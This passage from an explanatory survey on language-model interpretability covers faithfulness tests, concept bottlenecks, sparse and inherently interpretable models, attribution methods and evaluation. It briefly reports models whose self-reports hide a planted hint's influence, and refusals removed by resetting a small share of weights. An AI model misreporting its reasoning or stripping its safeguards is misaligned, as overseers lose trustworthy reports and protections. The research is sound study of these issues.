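Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people should always check even trained self-reports against more rigorous methods. The experiments above suggest several checks:

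- The report should help people predict new answers, and help more than another model's explanation of the same answer.
- Changing something that the report calls important should change the answer. If the model says that only the state matters, swapping in another Texan city should leave "Austin" in place.
- The report should mention a planted hint when the hint changed the answer, and should not blame the hint when it made no difference. Both rates matter. Before training, Qwen3-8B said that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although this was true in about half of the cases. It was nearly always right when the hint had no effect and nearly always wrong when it did.
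- For a chain of thought, Barez and colleagues recommend finding the activations that correspond to each written step and ablating them. If the step is real, later steps or the answer should change.
- The report should change when the model's internals change and the prompt does not. The edit from "Texas" to "California" that could test a verbaliser would work here too, with the model itself saying which state it had in mind. It would have to reply without seeing its own answer, because a model that has just written "Sacramento" can work out "California" from that.

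## Can a model be built so that its workings are readable?

A model's account of itself needs so much checking because ordinary training doesn't require it to match the computation. Ordinary training also doesn't require activations and components to be readable. Intrinsic designs try to avoid these problems by building the model with readable parts.

Under Gao and colleagues' test, the readable parts must lie on the path that computes the output. All of an ordinary model's neurons lie on that path, but few are readable. A sparse autoencoder's features are often readable but fail the test because the model doesn't compute with them. The survey also allows designs in which some information bypasses the readable parts, which it describes as giving up some fidelity for better performance.

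### Examples of the five design principles

The oldest example of functional transparency is the generalised additive model, from 1986:

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Each fᵢ is a curve a person can plot. With words as inputs, such a model could answer the Dallas question. "Capital" would add to the score of every capital and "Dallas" to the score of every Texan city, and only Austin would get both. But each word contributes the same amount whatever words surround it, so "not" could never reverse the meaning of another word. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks combine many such curves in layers and can express far more. According to Barez and colleagues, they take more resources to train than standard networks, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

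Backpack language models illustrate representational decomposability. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed "sense vectors", so "capital" might have one for cities and one for money. The output is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text. Editing a sense vector therefore has a predictable effect, although it is still hard to see why the network produces those weights.

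The usual example of explicit modularisation is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of these models route tokens to spread the work evenly, so their routing shows little about meaning. Apollo-MoE instead organises its experts by language family. Its routing is easier to interpret, but for the Dallas prompt it would show little more than that the text is in English.

Latent sparsity induction includes weight-sparse training, described below. Gao and colleagues also list gated linear units in this category. Many ordinary models use these units in their MLP layers without being readable, so the category seems too broad.

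The remaining principle, concept alignment, mostly takes the form of concept bottlenecks.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. A simple version for the Dallas question would work as follows:

1. The designers choose concepts, such as "the state is Texas" and "the question asks for a capital", and label the training examples with them.
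2. A first network g reads the prompt x and gives each concept a value between 0 and 1, so c = g(x).
3. A second network f computes the answer from those values alone, so y = f(c).

Training penalises both wrong concepts and wrong answers. If f is a weighted sum, anyone can see what each concept contributed. With illustrative weights:

| Concept | Value | Weight for "Austin" | Weight for "Houston" | Weight for "Sacramento" |
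|---|---|---|---|---|
| State is Texas | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| State is California | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Asks for a capital | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total score | | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If a person sets "Texas" to 0 and "California" to 1, "Sacramento" scores 7 and "Austin" only 3.

The answer depends on these values, but they may encode more than their labels indicate. Suppose g gives "Texas" a value of 0.91 for Dallas and 0.97 for Houston. If the two networks train together, a sufficiently flexible f can learn to distinguish the cities by the second decimal. The value labelled "Texas" then also encodes the city, which researchers call leakage. To avoid this, Koh and colleagues trained f on the true labels, which are exactly 0 or 1, so that it never learns to use the decimals.

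A bottleneck without leakage loses everything the concepts omit. Without a concept for rivers, the model could not output the name of the river that runs through Dallas. Hybrid designs therefore add an unlabelled channel z, so that y = f(c, z). The extra channel improves accuracy, but z may also contain the state, and f could then compute y without using the labelled concept. CB-LLM, a hybrid bottleneck for language models, uses adversarial training to remove information about the labelled concepts from z.

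### Fewer connections instead of named concepts

Weight-sparse training limits the network's connections without fixing its concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights in each table after every training step and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain, so each neuron receives input from only a few others.

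On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance, so it was necessary as well as sufficient.

If a weight-sparse model has a "Texas" neuron, a researcher still has to find and name it after training, because training does not assign concepts to particular neurons. This requires the same kinds of ablation as for an ordinary model. Weight sparsity therefore makes post-hoc analysis easier but does not replace it.

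*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In sparse models of code and simple stories, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The share of all weights that could be explained is higher but less impressive, because it includes the zeros, whose explanation is just that there is no connection. One weight can also play different roles in different circuits.

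According to Barez and colleagues, the method needs much more computing than ordinary training, and keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Leo Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model. Features found in the sparse model could then help explain the dense one. As with a transcoder's replacement model, someone would have to check that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

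### A readable model with eight billion parameters

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a much larger model with a hybrid bottleneck, which they built at Guide Labs. They wanted a user to be able to ask three things about any output:

- **Input attribution:** how much would the score of "Austin" fall if the model had no information about the word "Dallas"?
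- **Concept attribution:** how much did each concept add to the score, and how much is left unexplained?
- **Training data attribution:** which training passages does the model represent in a similar way to its output? They do not claim that these passages caused it.

One design thus covers three explaining factors that surveys usually put in separate categories.

The first change was to the training data. No suitable list of concepts existed, so a language model tagged 44 million passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. To check that people could recognise the concepts, the researchers showed annotators only the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

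The second change was to train Steerling to fill in randomly masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token. The mask appears so often in training that the model learns to treat it as missing information. This makes the mask a better baseline for integrated gradients than a vector of zeros, which has no particular meaning to most models. It only partly solves the problem, because integrated gradients also uses blends of the mask and the real token, which don't occur in training.

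The third change was a concept module between the last layer and the output table. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of learned directions for the named concepts. The second part, u, is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and ε is whatever remains. The output table is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

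score of "Austin" = k · w + u · w + ε · w

where w is the table's row for "Austin". Additional loss terms train k to match the labels, train u to capture what k misses, and discourage overlap between the two. During training, the researchers also dropped ε at random so that the model would rely on it less. To limit leakage, they at first replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels and only gradually let the model use its own predictions.

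### Does transparency cost performance?

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The scores are averages over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
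| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 10% below the average of the others, which Madsen and colleagues reasonably call competitive given the difference in computing. The instruction-tuned version scores about a quarter below. Neither gap isolates the effect of the concept module, because the models also differ in their data and training. Steerling also had problems unrelated to concepts, including training that masked too many words in the later stages, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak before further training reversed the drop.

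Their scaling experiments are a fairer test. They trained models with and without the module, with between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters in the main network, and fitted a curve to the best loss L at each amount of computing C:

L = a · C^α

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster. For models that predict the next word, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For masked models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. Taken literally, these figures imply that the readable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation, which is that the module hampers the smallest models most. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the module's shrinking share of the model.

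They conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. This is plausible, but they report no eight-billion-parameter model without the module, and Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest runs in these experiments. The curve for readable models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72, but this doesn't show what loss an ordinary model would have reached.

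In another experiment, they removed ε from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. Its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning ended at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept ε in Steerling.

Other designs also differ in how much they reduce efficiency. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and the model's attribution graphs became easier to analyse. Weight sparsity, which constrains the whole network, is much less efficient. Making one part of a model readable can reduce efficiency only slightly, especially if information can go around that part, but making the whole model readable has so far reduced it a lot.

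### Is a built-in explanation faithful?

Madsen and colleagues require more than a built-in explanation. The explanation must also predict the effect of changing the model, the changes must resemble what the model was trained on, the labels must be accurate, and the readable parts must account for a stated share of the output.

Their own model is an example of why these conditions matter. The three parts of h always add up exactly because ε is defined as the remainder. One could split any model's final vector this way, even with random directions in place of concepts, so the exact sum is not evidence that the labels are right. When someone edits a concept, ε also has to stay fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the change completely.

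The concept module accounts for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's scores. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the named ones explain. After instruction tuning, the module's share rose to 89%, but the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86.

The module also comes after all 32 layers of the network. For the Dallas prompt, it might show that a concept such as "state capitals" raised the score of "Austin", but not whether earlier layers had first identified Texas or had recalled the answer directly. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the entire model understandable.

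The training data attribution is less built in than the rest. The search index holds vectors from a separate model, and a small network converts Steerling's activations to match them, so the passages the search returns may reflect how that other model represents similarity as well as how Steerling does.

Steering, or adding a concept's direction to the activations, should make the model write about that concept. Before the researchers trained Steerling for this, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active in the module, however strongly they added the direction. For the others, the text often got worse. Steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing the concept and writing well. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training raised steering's score to 1.15.

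A network can also keep mixing concepts in its neurons despite a constraint meant to prevent it. Barez and colleagues describe SoLU, an activation function that makes a few neurons in each layer dominate, in the hope that each will stand for one concept. Those neurons became easier to read, but the weaker neurons still mixed many concepts, and a later rescaling step amplified them again.

Post-hoc methods can help detect such problems. In the Dallas example, a researcher could train a probe to guess the city from the value of the "Texas" concept alone. If the probe could tell Dallas from Houston, the label would be incomplete. She could then round the value to 0 or 1. If any answers changed, that would show that the model had been using the extra information.

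## Where do the categories blur?

Steerling's design combines kinds of explanation that most surveys keep apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that these kinds have more in common than one would expect from their names, and that separate research communities developed much the same techniques and applied them to different things.

### One definition for three kinds of attribution

The three kinds share a definition: each scores a set of factors for their effect on the output f(x). Most methods compute the scores with one of three techniques. Perturbation changes or removes members of the set and measures what happens to the output. Gradient methods estimate such changes from sensitivities. Linear approximation fits a weighted sum that predicts the effects of many changes. Condensed, their comparison looks like this:

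| Technique | Input | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: change one at a time | Occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | patching |
| Perturbation: average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Perturbation: learn a mask | L2X | – | subnetwork pruning |
| Gradient: first-order | gradient times input | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Gradient: second-order | Integrated Hessians | influence functions | – |
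| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

GradDot takes the dot product of the loss gradients of a training example and an answer, as TracIn does at a single step. COAR scores each model component and adds the scores to predict the effect of ablating several components, much as a datamodel adds scores for training documents. Zhang and colleagues treat the empty cells as suggestions for new methods.

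Ideas have already moved between columns, as when researchers drew on integrated gradients for attribution patching. The rows for mask learning and gradient methods also overlap. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a mask over components by repeatedly picking a random number k, keeping roughly the k highest-scoring components, and adjusting the scores to preserve the model's answer. They prove that a single step of this training gives, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients.

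### A network small enough to check by hand

Techniques can be identical and still give very different scores, because the scores answer different questions. Take a network with two inputs and two components:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

output = 2h₁ + h₂

With both inputs at 1, the output is 4. Setting one number to zero at a time gives:

| Set to zero | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
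| nothing | 2 | 0 | 4 | – |
| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| h₂ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All four scores are correct. The output depends three times as much on x₁ as on x₂, and at these inputs all of the output comes through h₁.

The output is 3x₁ + x₂ with h₂ and would be 2x₁ + 2x₂ without it, so h₂ is the reason x₁ counts for more than x₂. It scores 0 only because the two inputs happen to be equal, which makes h₂ zero already.

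Patching brings out its role. Instead of setting a component to zero, a researcher can give it the value it has when one of the inputs is zero:

| Input set to zero in the other run | Fall from patching h₁ | Fall from patching h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The component scores now add up to the input scores, and h₂ counts in favour of x₁ and against x₂. The sums match exactly because this network is linear, but in a language model the effects of components usually interact. None of these scores explains why training gave the network the weights 2 and 1.

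### Methods that fit two categories

An attention weight is a number inside the network, but people often present it as a score for a word. Calderon and Reichart class attention-based explanations as feature attributions because the token at a position usually stands for the internal state there. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use ablations to learn how well each attention head's weights indicate the influence of earlier tokens. Their method is still input attribution because it explains the output in terms of tokens, even though it uses information from inside the model.

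Surveys also disagree about how to classify interventions that use probes. Calderon and Reichart class reading "Texas" from an activation as probing, but they class experiments that remove the direction a probe has found as counterfactual methods. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, put both uses under "semantic interpretation", the study of what a model represents. The first use explains the activation and the second explains the model's answer, but both concern the same concept, so the classification depends on whether a survey sorts by what is explained or by the concept.

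Zhang and colleagues do not count sparse autoencoders as component attribution, because an autoencoder creates new units, called learned features, instead of scoring existing ones. Once these features exist, however, researchers can score them just like neurons. Arora and colleagues, for example, use their method on attention heads, neurons and learned features.

The boundary between inputs and components depends on where the analysis starts. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) treats the activations of one layer as "simplified input features" and applies integrated gradients and similar methods to them. In the small network, this approach would start at h₁ and h₂ and classify their scores of 4 and 0 as input attribution. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark lists the model's input as one node of a circuit, alongside the attention heads and MLP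 layers.

Arora and colleagues also scored the changes that training had made to individual weights. Resetting 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values in the base model removed its refusals while maintaining its capabilities. This method explains a behaviour by weight changes, which are inside the network but come from training. It shows where training stored the behaviour but doesn't identify the training examples that produced it, so it fits neither component attribution nor training data attribution very well.

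Chain of thought is harder to place, because the same sentence can have three roles. Suppose a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then answers "Austin". If the target is the sentence, the sentence is an output. If the target is the word "Austin", the sentence is part of the input, and a researcher can score its words along with those of the question. If the target is the whole process from question to answer, the sentence is an intermediate result, and changing its "Texas" to "California" resembles patching. Calderon and Reichart class chain of thought as a natural language explanation, which describes how people use the text but doesn't specify which of these roles it has.

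Activation verbalisers produce sentences, like self-explaining models, but usually explain an activation, like probes. Barez and colleagues discuss them in the same chapter as probes. Calderon and Reichart cite Patchscopes among mechanistic methods, in a group that translates internal states into words. Both choices make sense, because what a method explains matters more here than the form of its output. Even when the verbaliser is a retrained copy of the model under study, it seems closer to a probe with an unusually wide range of outputs than to a self-explaining model.

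### Training data behind a concept

Training data attribution normally explains an output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use it to explain the activity of a direction inside the model. The direction v can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and its activity on a prompt x is v · a(x), where a(x) is the activation at some layer. They take the influence function and replace the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of this activity. Leaving aside the sign, the score of a training example z is

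∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with the gradients taken over the model's parameters. For the Dallas prompt, v could be a "Texas" direction. The score would then estimate which documents taught the model to activate "Texas" when it reads "Dallas", while an ordinary influence function estimates which documents made "Austin" likely. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had earlier pursued the same aim, building on datamodels and TRAK.

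Kowal and colleagues wanted to avoid a known weakness of influence functions, which often favour documents that merely share words with the output. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Ranking by Concept Influence worked better than ranking by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

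They also derived cheaper versions by dropping parts of the formula. The simplest, called a vector filter, is

score of z ≈ v · a(z)

Scoring 1,000 training examples with a linear probe took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. A model trained on the 5% of a set of real assistant conversations that the probe rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the probe sometimes failed completely on data far from the behaviour in question, such as mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes.

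It is debatable whether a vector filter counts as training data attribution, because it measures how strongly an example activates a concept in the model before fine-tuning, not how the model would differ without that example. Kowal and colleagues found that scores from their vector-based methods mostly agreed more with each other than with scores from influence functions, and concluded that the two families measure different kinds of influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also sorts 12 methods into four groups by the information they use, such as loss gradients, the model's internal states or word overlap. Methods that share an explaining factor can therefore rely on different evidence.

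### Do shared techniques make one field?

Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the three kinds of attribution belong to separate fields for good reasons. Researchers who score inputs may want to compare their results with a model built to be readable, those who score training data may want to choose a smaller training set, and those who score components may want to remove the unnecessary ones. A method can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the others. Zhang and colleagues accept that methods are easier to compare within each field, but maintain that a common framework helps researchers share solutions.

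Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that methods can differ in their basic assumptions even when they share a technique. They compare four methods that pass information backwards through a network. Using plain gradients assumes that calculus can find the explanation. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, relies on how well those regions locate the object. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as scores that add up to approximately the output, and its inventors supported it mainly with visual evidence. Integrated gradients explains an input only relative to a baseline. Mattioli and colleagues warn that comparing methods with different assumptions "may be difficult or meaningless".

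Some of their labels fit poorly. For example, they call integrated gradients "postmodern", although its inventors justified it with explicit mathematical requirements. But they are right that methods with the same formula don't necessarily share a standard of success.

Attribution also provides only part of what mechanistic researchers want. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies locate a component with a causal effect and treat that as finding a mechanism. A full mechanism also includes what each part does and how the parts work together. In the small network, the score of 4 for h₁ does not show that h₁ adds the inputs. Vilas and colleagues cite a study in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not show researchers where to edit it.

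The categories are still useful, even though the shared-technique argument holds for methods that produce scores. Separating methods by explaining factor works if researchers state where the input ends. The target matters just as much, as the probe and Concept Influence show. Training data is also a distinct category because testing its influence directly requires retraining.

### Levels of explanation

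Some researchers divide the field differently, using a scheme from cognitive science. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also uses them.

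At the computational level, the small network computes 3x₁ + x₂. At the algorithmic level, it takes a sum and a difference and combines them. At the implementation level, it has two units with certain weights. Another network could compute the same function by setting h₁ = 3x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and adding them. Zeroing each input in turn would again lower the output by 3 and 1, but zeroing each component would also lower it by 3 and 1, instead of 4 and 0. Only the component scores therefore distinguish the two algorithms.

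The computational level also includes explanations based on the training objective, which the five explaining factors leave out. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A model trained to predict likely text tends to do better when the right answer is likely. The objective explains this pattern better than any particular word, neuron or document does. By the same reasoning, a model might be more accurate when the answer is "Austin" than when it is a capital mentioned less often.

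Marr's levels are less successful at sorting methods. Ku and colleagues place both patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, though they acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Davies and Khakzar, who also start from Marr, place autoencoders under representations and patching under algorithms, which both belong to Marr's middle level. Training documents have no obvious place in the levels either. Davies and Khakzar mention earlier work that applied the levels to the learning process, with the training algorithm in the middle, but that work describes how models learn in general and does not pick out a particular document.

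Vilas and colleagues point out that a researcher can describe an implementation in terms of neurons, circuits or larger modules without changing the level of explanation, so the levels don't correspond to the size of the parts.

Levels therefore seem better suited to sorting claims than to sorting methods. Patching the activation above "Dallas" can support the claim that this activation affects the answer, which is about the implementation. It can also support the claim that the model identifies the state before it recalls the capital, which is about the algorithm. The claim about the algorithm needs more evidence, because the researcher also has to show that the part she patched represents the state and not just the city.

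## How faithful is each kind, and can the scores be compared?

An explanation of "Austin" that mentions Texas can be convincing (plausible) without being true of the model (faithful). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue that researchers should test the two properties separately. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

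They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need an explanation. They also reject tests of whether explanations help people with a task. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answers.

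### A common form for the tests

That leaves checking the explanation against the model. If a model identifies the state before the capital, then replacing "Texas" with "California" in its activations should produce "Sacramento". A researcher can make the change and compare the result with the prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general formula for such comparisons:

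error of explanation e = average over q of D(model's result for q, e's prediction for q)

Here q is a question about the model, such as what it would answer after a certain edit, and D measures how far apart the two results are. A lower error means a more faithful explanation. Researchers still have to choose the questions, the form an explanation may take, and the measure of error. Probe accuracy also fits the formula, but each question is only which label goes with an activation, and no intervention is involved.

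Madsen and colleagues use a similar rule in their definition of an interpretable model. If an explanation predicts that a score will change by Δ̂, and the score actually changes by Δ, they require

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance.

The next table puts the usual tests into this form.

| Kind of explanation | Intervention | What researchers measure | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | delete the high-scoring words, or all the others | change in the answer's probability | how the model got from the words to the answer |
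| Concept counterfactual | change one concept in the text | gap between the predicted and actual change in output | the steps inside the model |
| Probe or lens | remove or swap the direction it found | change in the answer | copies of the information elsewhere |
| Activation verbaliser | edit the activation and keep the prompt | whether the description changes to match | whether the model uses the information |
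| Components | patch or ablate them | share of the behaviour recovered or lost | backup components, and other circuits that fit equally well |
| Training data attribution | remove documents and retrain | correlation between predicted and actual losses | whether the result holds for other training runs |
| Self-explanation | add a hint, or edit the written reasoning | how often the text mentions the hint, or the answer changes | influences that nobody planted |
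| Built-in concepts | change a concept's value | gap between the predicted and actual change in score | extra information under the label, and earlier layers |

### Why the scores are not on one scale

Suppose an input attribution method gives "Dallas" a score of 0.09, "capital" 0.08 and "state" 0.01, and deleting each word lowers the probability of "Austin" by 0.88, 0.82 and 0.10 respectively. The scores are in the same order as the real effects, so their rank correlation is 1, but they are too small by 0.54 on average. For the same prompt, a circuit recovers 0.6 of the difference in logits between the Dallas and Oakland prompts. The word scores aren't necessarily more faithful than the circuit just because 1 is higher than 0.6. The rank correlation measures only whether the scores are in the right order, while the 0.6 measures the size of an effect on logits, after a change other than deleting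 a word.

Even measures of the same thing can disagree. In the earlier circuit example, m was 6 for the whole model, 5 for the circuit alone and 1 with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues' formula subtracts the 1 from both other values before dividing, which gives a faithfulness of 0.8. Barez and colleagues' proposed sufficiency score divides 5 by 6, which gives 0.83. These scores are close, but an empty circuit would score 0 on the first measure and 0.17 on the second. Results also depend on the corrupted prompt, which, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes, essentially defines the task.

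The word "completeness" is used even less consistently. In integrated gradients, it means that the scores add up to the change in output. For Arora and colleagues' circuits, the best completeness score is 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task, whereas for Barez and colleagues a higher score is better.

A test that suits one category can give a low score to a correct explanation from another. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not defend, an assumption in many tests that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions counts as unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues' rule for input scores has the same effect, which is reasonable for that category. But a circuit method should distinguish a model that works out the state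 from one that has memorised every capital, even if their predictions match.

Scores are comparable when the methods are tested on the same questions about the same model with the same error measure, as in each track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. To compare word scores with a circuit, a researcher would have to use each to predict the same result, such as how far the model's score for "Austin" falls when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". That comparison would be fair, but it would ignore most of what the circuit was meant to explain.

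### Inputs and activations the model never meets

Many of these tests put the model into a state it would never reach in normal use. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives the example of a BERT model that is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Each word is then scored by replacing it with BERT's mask token. The mask never appeared in that training, so the model's output for it reflects the model's state before that training, and every word's score depends on that output. Training on masked text as well would prepare the model for the mask, but it would also produce a different model.

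The same thing happens with activations. For example, researchers sometimes ablate a component by replacing its activation with its average, but the average of the vectors for fifty states may not represent any state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention, including patching and alignment search, often produce activations outside the model's natural range. It notes that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.

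Such activations are harmless if the rest of the network processes them like normal ones, but misleading if they trigger a pathway that ordinary text does not. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. A patch that changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore weaker evidence if the researcher had to push the activation far from its usual values.

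Word deletion and ablation share this weakness, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland" avoids most of the problem because the new prompt is an ordinary sentence. Patching in activations from real prompts also helps, although a California activation in the middle of a Texas prompt may still be an unusual combination. Retraining without certain documents avoids the problem entirely because the new model processes ordinary text without intervention.

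### Does faithfulness require causal evidence?

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, argue that explanations without causal evidence can't be relied on to be faithful. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A faithful explanation accurately describes the reasoning behind a model's predictions.
2. So if an explanation ranks one concept's influence above another's, the first concept must really have the larger effect. They call this order-faithfulness.
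3. A concept's effect is the average change in the output when someone changes the concept, which can differ from the gap between existing texts that have it and texts that don't.
4. Observed data cannot settle the order of these effects. For any method that uses only observed data, one can construct a slightly different situation, with a hidden common cause and another model, in which the method gives the same ranking but the true order is reversed. The method must be wrong in one of the two situations.
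5. Counterfactuals that match the result of a real intervention give the right order on average.

Comparing existing restaurant reviews can rank the effects of food and service in the wrong order. Suppose reviews criticising the food score 0.70 lower than reviews praising it, and the gap for service is 0.60. Suppose also that when editors change only what a review says about one aspect, the score changes by 0.50 for food and 0.55 for service. Comparing existing reviews would put food first, although service has the larger effect.

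The second step applies only to explanations of outputs. A researcher who trains a probe to find out what an activation contains makes no claim about what influenced the output. Calderon and Reichart accept correlational evidence for some purposes, such as helping scientists find hypotheses to test later in a controlled experiment.

The fourth step is a worst-case result, like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attribution scores. It shows that a method based on observed data can fail, but not that the method fails for a particular model and dataset. It also doesn't seem to cover methods such as occlusion, which run the model on altered inputs.

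The fifth step depends on good counterfactuals. To write them, Gat and colleagues need a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts they believe influence which others. If bad food also makes reviewers angry, an edit that changes the food but not the tone leaves out part of the food's effect. That is a mistake if the researcher wants the total effect, but not if they want only the direct one. The theorem does not rule out errors caused by a wrong graph or a careless edit.

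The argument is convincing for claims about why a model gave an answer. But order-faithfulness is only a necessary condition, because even perfect counterfactuals can't show which steps the model took.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating mechanistic work on five dimensions, because no single one is enough:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
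|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | whether scores match the effects of interventions | correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | how much of the behaviour the explanation covers | share of prompts on which changing the components has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | whether results survive changes that shouldn't matter | agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
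| Causal validity | whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | behaviour lost when they are ablated, compared with control tasks |
| Human interpretability | whether people can understand and use the explanation | gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour |

An explanation can do well on some dimensions and badly on others. For example, the circuits of heads and layers that Li and Subramani studied were consistent across examples but not specific to a task.

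The measures also depend on choices unrelated to the explanation, such as the number of control tasks. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. Suppose ablating a circuit lowers the score on state capitals by 4.5 and the score on each control task by 0.5. The same circuit then has a specificity of 4.5 / 5.5 = 0.82 with two control tasks and 4.5 / 8.5 = 0.53 with eight.

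Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics may be equally valid, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions takes substantial resources. They ask researchers to report failures and to compare each circuit with randomly chosen components of the same size. Their advice on individual methods covers sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes and steering vectors, but it is of little help to someone choosing between, say, a circuit and a list of influential documents.

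Explainability research often lacks even basic standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to that review, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal of explainability. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people, 23.5% of whom either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

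### Convincing explanations of random networks

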